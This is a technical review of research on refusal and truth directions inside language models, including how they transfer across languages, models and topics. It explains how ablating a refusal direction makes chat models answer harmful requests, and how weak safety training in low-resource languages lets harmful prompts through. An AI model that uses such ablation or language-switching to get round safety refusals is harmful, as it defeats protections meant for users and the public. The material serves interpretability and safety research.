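# How far refusal and truth directions in language models transfer across languages, models and topics

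## What it means for a direction to transfer

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train the network on a great deal of text, which produces a base model. They then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which produces a post-trained model, the kind used in chatbots. For every token of a prompt, the network computes long lists of numbers called activations. Each list is also a point in a space with many dimensions, and researchers have found that some properties of a text and some behaviors of a model correspond to single directions in that space.

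Refusal corresponds to a direction in a chatbot's activations. Adding that direction makes the chatbot decline requests it would normally answer, and removing it makes the chatbot answer requests it would normally decline. Truth seems to have a direction too, since activations for true and false statements separate along a line. Safety researchers hope to use such directions to monitor models and to learn how robust safety training is. Both uses depend on how far a direction transfers. A detector of false statements is of little use if it works only for geography, and a finding about refusals in English may not hold in Thai.

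### The residual stream and how to find a direction in it

Most current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that process all the tokens of a prompt together. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream, the vector of activations at each token, as a running sum. It starts as a vector representing the token, and each layer reads from it through a linear projection and adds its output back. The residual stream does no processing itself, but all the layers pass information through it, so it is the natural place to look for what later layers use. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

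The simplest recipe for finding a direction in this space is the difference in means. Run a model on two groups of inputs, average the activations of each group at the same layer and token position, and subtract:

r = (mean activation on group A) − (mean activation on group B)

The groups are harmful and harmless prompts for refusal, and true and false statements for truth. Dividing r by its length gives a unit direction u.

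*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines a probe as a classifier that learns to predict some property from a model's representations. A linear probe computes ŷ = g(w·x + b), where x is the activation, w and b are learned parameters, and g turns the score into a prediction. The vector w is also a direction, but training optimizes it only to predict the correct labels.

Two operations then change a model's behaviour by changing its activations. Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along u:

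x′ = x − (u·x)u

Addition pushes the activation along u by some amount a:

x′ = x + au

A hypothetical residual stream with two dimensions illustrates all of this. Two harmful prompts produce the activations (5, 1) and (7, 3), with mean (6, 2). Two harmless prompts produce (2, −1) and (4, −3), with mean (3, −2). The difference in means is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector u is (0.6, 0.8). An activation's score along u is 0.6 times its first coordinate plus 0.8 times its second. The harmful prompts score 3.8 and 6.6, and the harmless ones score 0.4 and 0. A probe with a threshold of 2.7, halfway between the two groups' mean scores, classifies all four prompts correctly.

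A new harmful prompt has its activation at (6, 3). It scores 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 6, far above the threshold. Ablation subtracts 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, 4.8) and leaves (2.4, −1.8), which scores 0. The part of the activation at right angles to u does not change. Adding 5u = (3, 4) to the harmless prompt at (2, −1) moves it to (5, 3), where it scores 5.4 and looks harmful.

### One direction for refusal

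Before anyone isolated a refusal direction, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) changed a model's output by adding vectors that needed as few as two sample prompts. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) then applied the difference in means to harmful and harmless prompts in 13 open-weight chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

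They found a single direction in each of the 13 models that affected refusal. Ablating it (removing it from the model's activations) largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Ablation might stop refusals merely by damaging the model, but damage would be unlikely to make a model refuse harmless requests in coherent sentences, so the second result is evidence against that explanation.

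The name "refusal direction" describes what the vector does, and the paper leaves open what it represents inside the model. It might represent the decision to refuse or something that usually leads to that decision. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises later work in which a model's recognition of harm and its refusal do not always occur together. It also reports evidence for families of directions that can each control refusal, so "single" is best taken to mean that one direction is enough, though others may also do so.

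### Three things that "universal" can mean

Thirteen successes in thirteen models invite the word "universal". Authors use that word, and "transfer" with it, for at least three different findings.

The result of Arditi and colleagues is a case of rediscovery, in which the same method, run afresh on another model, finds a working direction there. This shows that a single direction is enough to control refusal in chat models. It is much weaker evidence that the models share a concept, because the experimenters supply the same two groups of prompts each time, and the similarity comes partly from that choice. Any model that refuses harmful prompts must distinguish them from harmless ones somehow. If the difference is roughly linear, the method will find it, even if two models make the distinction on quite different grounds.

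Direct transfer is a stricter standard than rediscovery, because a direction from one setting must work unchanged in another that shares the same activation space, such as a second language or topic within one model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, use "universal" in this sense. They extract a refusal direction from prompts in one language, ablate it while the same model answers prompts in another, and count how often the model complies. They repeat the test in several model families, so the paper also reports a rediscovery, in this case of transfer between languages. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports a similar test between English and Chinese in LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right.

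Successful direct transfer is the strongest of the three kinds of evidence for a shared representation. The experimenter has refitted nothing, so the obvious explanation is that the model uses one direction in both settings. However, this evidence concerns only one model at a time. It also does not show which concept the two settings share, since a direction that represented violent or criminal subject matter would also transfer from English to German. Failure is harder to interpret because the model may hold the same information in the second setting at a layer the test did not examine.

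Directly copying a direction between two separately trained models does not work. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis, so rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Suppose a second toy model is the first one after a quarter turn, so that every activation (p, q) becomes (−q, p). Its harmful prompts now average (−2, 6) and its harmless ones (2, 3). Both averages score 3.6 along the old direction (0.6, 0.8), so the copied direction does not separate the groups, even though the two models compute the same thing and the second has its own refusal direction at (−0.8, 0.6).

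Real models do not quite follow the theory. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, published by the AI company Anthropic, reports that individual coordinates carry special significance in practice, and tentatively attributes this to the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights in training. This does not make it easier to copy a direction from one model to another, because two models that each have special coordinates need not use the same coordinate for the same thing.

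Mapped transfer gets round the problem with a translation. Researchers run the same inputs through both models, fit a map from the activations of the source model to those of the target, and carry the direction across. Whether this shows a shared concept depends heavily on the map. Write W for a linear map that sends each source activation close to the target's activation for the same prompt. Because W is linear, it also sends averages to averages:

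W(source harmful mean − source harmless mean) ≈ target harmful mean − target harmless mean

The right-hand side is the target's own difference in means. A map that fits harmful and harmless prompts well will therefore produce a working refusal direction almost automatically, and the direction's success adds little evidence beyond the map's good fit.

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) raise this objection in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* and address it by restricting the map to a rotation, which cannot stretch or reshape a space. A rotation fits well only if the two sets of points already have much the same shape. They mapped a refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, into Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model that processes text through a running internal state instead of attention. Before any ablation, Falcon-Mamba gave unsafe answers to 10.5% of harmful prompts. The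 share was 44.0% after ablating the rotated direction, 41.5% after ablating the model's own refusal direction, and 9.0% after ablating a random direction put through the same rotation.

For any two directions, some rotation turns one onto the other, so a good match on a single axis proves little by itself. Bosco and Srinivasan therefore go too far when they write that a rotation has no freedom to synthesise a direction. Their stronger evidence comes from using the rotation to transfer a probe for harmful prompts and testing it on a category of harm left out of the fitting. On the hardest such category, the target's own probe and the transferred one both weakened, to 0.78 and 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. If the rotation had only aligned one axis, there would be no particular reason for both probes to weaken on the same category. When they fitted the rotation on mismatched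 prompts, the transferred probe fell to 0.33.

*PRISM* (2026), a study of models that call external tools, takes another precaution and fits its map on benign inputs only. The map cannot learn the contrast between harmful and harmless from labelled examples, so a direction that still works after mapping is better evidence that the two spaces correspond. Mapped transfer is hardly stronger evidence than rediscovery when the map is flexible and the fitting data include harmful prompts. With a rigid map or benign data, it becomes some evidence that the two models share a representation.

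### Changing behaviour and sorting statements

Experiments on refusal and truth mostly measure different things. Refusal experiments measure the effect of an intervention. They ablate or add a direction and report the compliance rate, the share of harmful prompts that the model answers instead of refusing. Truth experiments usually measure classification accuracy, by scoring statements along a direction and checking how well the scores separate true from false. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, also intervened, and found that probes of similar accuracy differed widely in their effect on the model's output.

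Refusal directions and truth probes also differ in how they are selected. Following Arditi and colleagues, Wang and colleagues compute many candidate differences in means and keep the one whose removal lowers refusal most. A refusal direction has therefore passed an intervention test in its original setting before anyone tests whether it transfers. A truth probe has passed a classification test, but its training doesn't check whether the model uses the information the probe detects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that an activation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

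The toy model shows how this can happen. Many directions can detect a property even when only a few control the behaviour that goes with it. The second coordinate alone separates the four original prompts perfectly, since the harmful ones have 1 and 3 there and the harmless ones have −1 and −3. The first coordinate, which is at right angles to the second, also separates them perfectly. But erasing the second coordinate from the new harmful prompt at (6, 3) leaves (6, 0), which still scores 3.6 along u. If the later layers respond to u, the model will still refuse.

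Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found the same pattern in Gemma 2-2B-it, a small post-trained model from Google. They asked it 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of a country that does not exist, and 50 matching questions about real ones. A linear probe separated the two sets without error from the fifth layer on. A difference-in-means direction did too, but steering with it made the model decline less often and make up more answers. Steering with a second direction that also detected the difference, built from the model's output vocabulary, cut fabrication from about 70% to about 40%.

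The second direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction that produces refusals. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two directions and is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. For unrelated directions in a space of that size, its magnitude is typically about 0.02. For another behaviour, wrapping computer-readable output in formatting marks, the same direction could be used to detect the marks and, when added, removed them in every case. None of 100 random directions had any effect.

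This result comes from one small model, and its refusal direction came from words typical of refusals, so the angle does not measure the direction Arditi and colleagues found. Galeone and colleagues also show that the cosine does not predict which behaviours a researcher can steer. But evidence from Falcon-Mamba supports their main point. Bosco and Srinivasan could perfectly separate harmful from harmless prompts in that model using the step size, an internal quantity that sets how much each token writes into the running state, yet holding the step size constant did not change refusal. *Representation Without Control* (2026) concludes that testing whether a variable can be both read and used for steering is stricter than testing either alone.

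Each kind of test can also mislead in its own way. If a model already answers most harmful prompts in a language, its compliance rate can't rise much, so the test can show only a small effect. The rate also depends on what the judge, usually another model, counts as an answer. One of the comparison methods that Bosco and Srinivasan ran on Falcon-Mamba scored 100% attack success, although only 9.5% of its outputs were coherent, because the judge counted broken text as compliance.

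On the same data, a truth direction can have a high AUROC but an accuracy no better than guessing. Accuracy requires a threshold, whereas AUROC does not. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and a value near 0 means the order is reversed. If all four toy prompts shift down by 5 along u, every harmful prompt still scores above every harmless one, so AUROC is 1. But all four now fall below the old threshold of 2.7, so accuracy drops to 50%.

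A refusal direction "transfers well" when it changes what a model does in the new setting, while a truth direction "transfers well" when it separates true statements from false ones there. A compliance rate of 90% and an AUROC of 0.9 therefore can't be compared directly. A refusal direction might control behaviour in a language where it separates harmful from harmless prompts poorly. Adding a truth direction might leave the model's output unchanged even in a language where the direction sorts statements almost perfectly.

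### Six comparisons

Two concepts and three kinds of boundary give six comparisons. The results from the 13 chat models and from Falcon-Mamba already give a partial answer for refusal across models.

| Boundary | Refusal direction | Truth direction |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Does a direction from one language change refusals in another? | Does a direction from one language sort statements in another? |
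| Models | Does the recipe work in each model, and does a mapped direction still change refusals? | Does the recipe work in each model, and how well does the result sort statements? |
| Topics or tasks | Does a direction from one kind of refusal control the others? | Does a direction from one subject, sentence form or kind of lie sort the others? |

Direct transfer is possible across languages and topics because a single model can process several of each. A comparison between models generally has to rely on rediscovery or on a map. The exception is a base model and the post-trained model made from it. The second starts from the weights of the first, so a researcher can at least try a direction from one in the other unchanged.

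Researchers already dispute whether refusal directions are universal. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) tests languages with little training data and finds a refusal direction parallel to the English one only in Belarusian. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes directions for 11 sets of refusals, some made for safety reasons and others because the model lacks an ability or the request lacks detail, and finds that these directions are distinct.

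All these experiments require access to a model's activations, and the interventions also change them while the model runs. Researchers outside the large AI companies can do that only with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Arditi and colleagues caution that their result may not hold for proprietary models.

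## Refusal across fourteen languages

Developers do most safety training in English, yet chatbots also refuse harmful requests in German, Thai and Korean. A model might use a separate mechanism for each language or the same one for all of them. Wang and colleagues looked for a single mechanism by testing whether a refusal direction found in one language also works in others.

### PolyRefuse

The study's dataset, PolyRefuse, contains the same requests in 14 languages. Its English prompts come from those Arditi and colleagues used. The harmful ones are from three collections for testing safety, and the harmless ones are from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Google Translate was used to translate them into the other 13 languages: German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch, Japanese, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic, Thai and Yoruba. The test set has 572 harmful prompts in each language.

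A difference in means can only capture refusal if the harmful prompts used to compute it make the model refuse. Wang and colleagues therefore filter the harmful prompts used to find directions. They keep a prompt only if the probability that the model's answer opens with a word typical of its refusals in that language, such as "Ich" in German, is at least one half. They do not filter the 572 test prompts.

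To measure compliance, Wang and colleagues translate every non-English answer into English and pass it to WildGuard, an open-source classifier that labels whether a response refuses. Any answer that does not refuse counts as compliance, even if it is harmless. In one Korean example, Gemma responded to a request for a body-shaming campaign by planning one that encouraged people to feel good about their bodies. They say such cases are a fairly small fraction of the total.

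Before any intervention, three small chat models from 2024 answered these shares of the harmful prompts:

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Japanese | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

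Wang and colleagues call a language safety-aligned if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it, and they class Yoruba as misaligned for Llama and Qwen. They set no numerical cutoff. Qwen answered more than 10% of harmful prompts in ten of the 14 languages, including 21% in Thai, which they still class as aligned.

Some of the differences between languages may come from the judge. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, ran the same test prompts through the same Llama model and scored its answers with several judges. In Korean, one judge counted 50.5% of the answers as refusals, and another counted 95.6% of the same answers. WildGuard's figure for Llama in Korean, about 71%, falls between the two. The gap was similar in Japanese, so Llama may be safer in both languages than the table indicates.

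Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful Yoruba prompts and 39.8% of harmless ones, so most of its Yoruba refusals may have little to do with harm. Poor translation is another possible cause of these refusals. When Wang and colleagues translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals, Yoruba scored 72 out of 100 for similarity of meaning and Dutch scored 91. Aziz and colleagues used the same Yoruba translations but got 92 from their own check, so it is unclear how much meaning the translations lost.

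### Removing and adding directions

Wang and colleagues first ablated the English refusal direction in chat models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Compliance with harmful prompts rose substantially in every language and every model. Even in Yoruba, where Gemma 2 already answered 57% of them, the rate rose to 87%.

The researchers also tested Llama's general abilities to see whether ablation had simply damaged the model. Ablating the English direction cut refusals in English from 99% to 2%, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 68.5 to 68.0. Ablating two other differences in means, taken from elsewhere in the model, lowered the MMLU score more, to about 66, and left refusals at 100% and 55%. These results suggest that ablating the English direction did little damage in English, but they don't show how well the model writes Thai or Korean afterwards.

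Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with directions from German, Chinese and Thai, because English dominates the training data and so might have been a special case. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma, ablating any one of these directions pushed compliance close to or above 90% in all the safety-aligned languages. In Yoruba, Gemma's compliance rose from about 58% to more than 90%. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred well.

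A direction from Yoruba transferred poorly, though somewhat better in Gemma, the model that refuses most often in that language. This does not show that Yoruba has its own refusal direction, because a direction estimated from few, noisy examples could fail in any language. PolyRefuse has 260 harmful training prompts per language, and if Llama refused those at the same rate as the test prompts, only about 45 would pass the filter. Some of these refusals would also be the indiscriminate kind that Aziz and colleagues found.

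In the reverse experiment, Wang and colleagues added refusal directions from English, German and Thai while the models read harmful prompts. Compliance fell to near 0% in most languages. This is weak evidence for Gemma, which had already complied with less than 8% of harmful prompts in every language but Yoruba. In Yoruba, adding the English direction cut Gemma's compliance only from 58% to 28%. Llama and Qwen started with higher compliance rates, and most of these also fell to near zero.

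Wang and colleagues say that refusal is hard to induce or remove in a language without safety alignment. That seems too strong for Gemma, where adding the refusal direction halved compliance in Yoruba and ablating it removed most of the refusals that remained. Wang and colleagues also added directions only to harmful prompts, so their experiment does not show whether adding them would make models refuse harmless requests in other languages, as Arditi and colleagues found in English.

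### Why the directions transfer

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the refusal directions of different languages are roughly parallel. They compared each language's refusal direction with the other languages' difference-in-means vectors at every layer and found high cosine similarities, which peaked around the layer where they extracted the direction.

Ablating one of two parallel directions also removes the other. If they are only roughly parallel, some of the second direction remains. Suppose r is the target language's own difference in means, and c is its cosine similarity with the direction that the experimenter ablates. The length of what remains is

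|r′| = |r| √(1 − c²)

Ablating one direction leaves 44% of the other's length even when the two are close to parallel, with a cosine of 0.9, and 87% when the cosine is 0.5. Since refusal collapsed almost completely, either the cosines were very high or the later layers respond mainly to the part of the direction that the languages share. Wang and colleagues present the cosines as heatmaps, which do not show which explanation is right.

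*Minionese* gives some support to the idea that the languages share only part of their geometry. It compares the direction that probes use to detect harm in English with those for 17 other languages, and finds angles of 40 to 65 degrees even for well-resourced languages such as Spanish and German. It also fits five perpendicular refusal directions in each of three models. Along the main one, harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones in other languages too, but the gap is smaller than in English (5.3 against 9.7 in Qwen, and 0.75 against 2.8 in Llama). Along the other four, the gap outside English is near zero or negative. The fitting procedure rewarded all five directions for working in other languages, so the main direction's success is not pure transfer, and the other four failed despite that reward.

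### Why some harmful prompts still get through

Llama answers 29% of harmful prompts in Korean and 2% in English, which is surprising if every language uses the same refusal direction. Wang and colleagues argue that harmful and harmless prompts separate less cleanly outside English, so a harmful prompt is more likely to fall between the two groups and fail to trigger a refusal. In their plots, the harmful prompts that the models answered lie between the two groups.

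They tested the idea by computing the difference between a model's mean activation on the harmful prompts it had answered and on those it had refused. Subtracting this difference made the models refuse at least three-quarters of the prompts they had answered. Adding it made them answer between 20% and 100% of the prompts they had refused, depending on the language and model. Some of these rates are based on very few prompts. In German, for example, Gemma had answered only eight of the 572 test prompts (1.4%).

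To measure how well the groups separate, Wang and colleagues use the silhouette score. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its own group, and b its average distance to the points in the other group. The point's score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score for the whole set is the average over all points. It is close to 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, near 0 when they overlap, and negative when points lie closer to the other group than to their own. The four toy prompts from the previous section, with harmful ones at (5, 1) and (7, 3) and harmless ones at (2, −1) and (4, −3), score 0.44. A probe classifies all four correctly, so a modest silhouette score does not mean that a model has lost the distinction.

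| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.496 | 0.389 | 0.306 |
| German | 0.218 | 0.241 | 0.288 |
| Chinese | 0.227 | 0.196 | 0.283 |
| Thai | 0.241 | 0.214 | 0.276 |
| Yoruba | 0.317 | 0.288 | 0.230 |

English scores highest in all three models, as the explanation predicts. But on Llama and Qwen, Yoruba scores above German, although both models refuse far more harmful prompts in German. Korean also scores above German on Llama, at 0.253, even though Llama answers 29% of harmful prompts in Korean and 3.5% in German. The five languages in the table fall in the expected order only on Gemma.

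Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group close to the harmless ones. The formula makes this plausible, because the silhouette score depends on the ratio of distances, not their absolute size. If every coordinate in the toy example is halved, the silhouette score is still 0.44, but the gap between the two groups' mean scores along the refusal direction shrinks from 5 to 2.5. A model that refuses only when an activation lies far enough along that direction would then be less likely to refuse the harmful prompts. This accounts for Yoruba's high silhouette score, but it also makes the measure a poor test of the explanation it is meant to support.

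Other studies do not find the anomaly. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* repeats the procedure on the larger Qwen2.5-14B and reports silhouette scores of 0.085 for Yoruba and 0.356 for English. The choice of harmless prompts may also matter. PolyRefuse takes its harmful and harmless prompts from different collections, so the silhouette score reflects differences in style and subject as well as in harm. *Minionese* pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one of the same structure, and its scores are lower for less-resourced languages in the same Llama and Qwen models that Wang and colleagues used.

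Aziz and colleagues challenge this explanation. They built a single direction from ten well-resourced languages and used it to score prompts in 23 languages. Its AUROC was above 0.85 in most of them, including several in which the model rarely refused. In the least-resourced languages, harmful prompts still tended to score higher than harmless ones, but their scores had shifted downward. Apparently, the model can represent the difference between harmful and harmless prompts and still fail to refuse the harmful ones, as in the halved toy example.

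### Is refusal independent of language?

Wang and colleagues' experiments support the claim that where a model refuses reliably in several languages, its refusals in all of them depend on one direction. This is narrower than their conclusion that the mechanisms behind refusal "seem fundamentally language-independent", but it is still a substantive result. A model could have refused German and Thai requests through separate directions, and ablating the German one would then have left Thai refusals intact.

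One reason to stop at the narrower claim is that a model processes every language with the same weights. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that multilingual models often use English as an internal pivot. Such a pivot predicts that the German, Chinese and Thai directions will work across languages, although Wang and colleagues treat their success as evidence for something more universal than a mechanism centred on English. If a model turns a Thai request into something close to its English representation before refusing or complying, the direction found with Thai prompts is the English direction, and it will work in German too. The shared direction might even predate safety training, which comparisons with base models can test.

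The prompts also share their content, since all 14 versions ask for the same things. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, tried to loosen this link. Native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili corrected machine translations of harmful prompts, then rewrote them to fit local culture and usage. For each version, the researchers calculated how much of the English refusal direction reappears in the language's own difference in means:

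retained share = (r_English · r_target) / (r_English · r_English)

The share was below 10% for nearly every pair of language and model, even with literal translations, so there was little overlap for the rewriting to reduce. The exception was Swahili in Llama, where the share was 27.3% for the literal prompts and 27.7% for the rewritten ones. The overlap there does not come from translated wording, but it could still come from shared subject matter, because the rewritten prompts keep the harmful intent of the originals.

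Aziz and colleagues also tested prompts less like the English ones, using IndoSafety, a benchmark in Indonesian and related languages that includes local risks such as regional separatism. When they added their direction from the ten well-resourced languages, Gemma's refusals of harmful prompts rose from 15% to 93%, and Llama's from 16% to 62%. A direction derived from PolyRefuse can therefore trigger refusals of quite different requests. But adding such a direction can cause refusals whatever the prompt is about, so the result is little evidence of whether the models normally use it to respond to local harms.

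These additions act on the last step, in which a model produces a refusal. The languages may share that step but not the earlier one, in which the model recognises harm. Wang and colleagues describe their analysis as "downstream" of recognition. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a sharp division between the two steps in Sarvam-30B, a model for English and the major Indian languages, with the refusal direction almost perpendicular to the harm-detection axis at every layer.

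Training experiments test language independence more directly, because if refusal were fully independent of language, the effects of training in English should carry over to other languages. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, trained models to prefer refusals over harmful answers on a dataset covering 12 European languages. Training in English alone did not make the models reliably safe in the other languages, even for the same categories of harm. Training in several languages could improve safety without lowering general performance. This fits a refusal mechanism whose final step is common to all languages but which some languages trigger less reliably.

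Wang and colleagues also say that transfer seems not to depend on how well-resourced a language is, but their evidence for this is thin. On a scale of language resources from 0 to 5, Polish is in class 4, Thai in class 3 and Yoruba in class 2. Yoruba is the only clearly low-resourced language in PolyRefuse, and its direction is the one that transferred poorly. In the replication on Qwen2.5-14B, directions from Bashkir and Tajik also failed, though one from Belarusian worked.

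## Refusal in languages where safety training is weak

Results for Yoruba alone cannot show whether weak safety training makes a refusal direction transfer poorly. Several studies from 2026 add about 20 languages that PolyRefuse left out. They also examine whether a model that answers a harmful request in a language such as Amharic failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and still did not refuse, which compliance rates alone cannot show.

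### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Anastasiia Ivanova repeated Wang and colleagues' procedure on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Ivanova machine-translated PolyRefuse into Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia) and Tajik (a close relative of Persian), and checked the translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian. The Bashkir check was the weakest, because Bashkir shares little with Russian beyond loanwords.

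Ivanova then took a direction from each of four languages and ablated it while the model answered harmful prompts in all four. The table gives the compliance rates, with the rates before ablation in the first row.

| Direction ablated | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
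| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The two right-hand columns are hard to read, because Qwen already answered about nine in ten harmful prompts in Bashkir and Tajik. Compliance cannot rise above 100%, so even a direction that removed every remaining refusal would add only 12 percentage points in Bashkir and 8 in Tajik. This is a ceiling effect. Ivanova corrects for it by calculating how much of the possible increase each ablation achieved:

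Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

Ablating the English direction raised compliance in Bashkir from 0.879 to 0.977, so Δ is 0.098 / 0.121, or about 0.81. In other words, the model had refused about 69 of the 572 Bashkir prompts and now refused about 13. Ablating Bashkir's own direction lowered compliance to 0.722, which gives −0.157 / 0.121, or about −1.30. The full set of normalised effects is:

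| Direction ablated | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Δ can never exceed 1, but in Bashkir it could fall as low as −7.3, so a Δ of −1.30 represents a drop of only 16 percentage points. The small denominators also make the values for Bashkir and Tajik prompts imprecise. Converted to this scale, Ivanova's 95% confidence interval for the Belarusian direction on Bashkir prompts runs from about −0.08 to 0.35, so that direction may have had no effect there.

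Ivanova's conclusion that directions from strongly misaligned languages do not reliably change refusal in any target language is nearly right for Bashkir but too strong for Tajik. Ablating the Tajik direction raised compliance from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian, a Δ of about 0.63 (0.472 / 0.753), and from 4.9% to 33.2% in English, a Δ of about 0.30 (0.283 / 0.951). Both increases are far larger than the confidence intervals. Ivanova also counts the Belarusian direction's effect of 0.56 on Tajik prompts as successful transfer, so it is inconsistent to call the Tajik direction's effect of 0.63 on Belarusian prompts a failure. Ivanova did not test a random direction, which would have helped show how much of the increase was specific to refusal.

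Directions work almost everywhere if they come from languages in which the model reliably refuses. The Tajik direction partly works, and the Bashkir direction hardly works.

### Too few refusals to learn from

Ablating the Bashkir direction does not reduce refusals even in Bashkir, which suggests a problem with the measurement. The method may have missed the refusal direction.

Finding a refusal direction is harder in these languages because the model refuses few harmful prompts. Wang and colleagues sample 128 harmful prompts from those that the model seems likely to refuse. If Qwen refused the 260 training prompts at the same rate as the test prompts, only about 31 would pass this filter in Bashkir and 21 in Tajik. The low refusal rate also makes it difficult to judge which candidate direction reduces refusal most.

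A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Let d be the true distance between the harmful and harmless means, s the typical distance of an activation from its own group's mean, and n and m the numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. If the sampling errors have no preferred direction, they are almost perpendicular to the true difference in a space with thousands of dimensions. The cosine similarity between the estimated direction and the true one is then about

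cos ≈ d / √(d² + s²(1/n + 1/m))

Suppose that the spread within each group of prompts, s, is four times the distance between the groups, d. With 128 prompts in each group, the cosine between the estimated and true directions is 0.89. With 21 harmful prompts and 128 harmless ones, it falls to 0.73. If the groups are also half as far apart, it falls to 0.47, and ablating the estimated direction would leave 88% of the true one. Ivanova did find weaker separation, with silhouette scores of 0.169 in Belarusian, 0.065 in Tajik and 0.046 in Bashkir.

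Noise would also explain why the Bashkir and English directions are almost exactly perpendicular at the layer Ivanova used (cosine −0.01), even though ablating the English direction removed about four-fifths of the refusals in Bashkir. The model's few refusals in Bashkir apparently depend on the English direction, which the Bashkir estimate misses.

Noise probably doesn't fully explain the failure in Bashkir. Tajik should have had fewer usable examples than Bashkir, but its direction transferred better. Ivanova also found that the Bashkir direction lines up best with the English one at later layers, and the Tajik direction at earlier ones. A direction that was pure noise should not line up with the English one at any layer. Recomputing the English direction from only 20 or 30 prompts could separate the two explanations, but Ivanova did not report doing this. If that direction still worked,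 a shortage of examples alone could not explain the failure in Bashkir.

Adding a direction avoids the ceiling, because a model that answers nearly everything can still refuse much more often. When Ivanova added the English direction, compliance fell from 88% to 41% in Bashkir, from 92% to 43% in Tajik, and to 1% in Belarusian. The English direction can therefore produce refusals in languages where the model rarely refuses by itself, though in Bashkir and Tajik it did so for only about half the prompts.

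### Recognising harm without refusing

Aziz and colleagues asked whether models fail to recognise harm in languages where safety training is weak, or recognise it but fail to act on it. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and grouped them by their share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web text. They classed the ten languages with shares above 1% as high-resource and the six with shares below 0.1% as low-resource: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

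Across small Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, the share of harmful prompts refused fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones. Gemma still refused 70.3% in the low-resource languages, compared with 32.5% for Llama and 28.8% for Qwen. The models refused about 10% of harmless prompts in these languages. Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge the responses and checked 600 of its labels by hand. Its labels matched the human ones 92.5% of the time, and most of the errors were answers counted as refusals.

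Aziz and colleagues call the direction they derived from the ten high-resource languages a harmfulness direction. It is also a refusal direction in the sense used by Arditi and colleagues, because removing it cut refusals in those languages to below 15% in all three models. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages still scored higher along this direction than harmless ones, but their scores were lower than in the high-resource languages.

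Suppose a model refuses any prompt that scores above 6, and that harmful prompts score about 10 in English and 5 in Khmer, while harmless ones score about 2 in English and 1 in Khmer. The scores still separate harmful from harmless Khmer prompts perfectly, but the model answers every harmful one because its score is below 6. A threshold of 3 would sort the Khmer prompts correctly, and one labelled example of each kind could be enough to find it.

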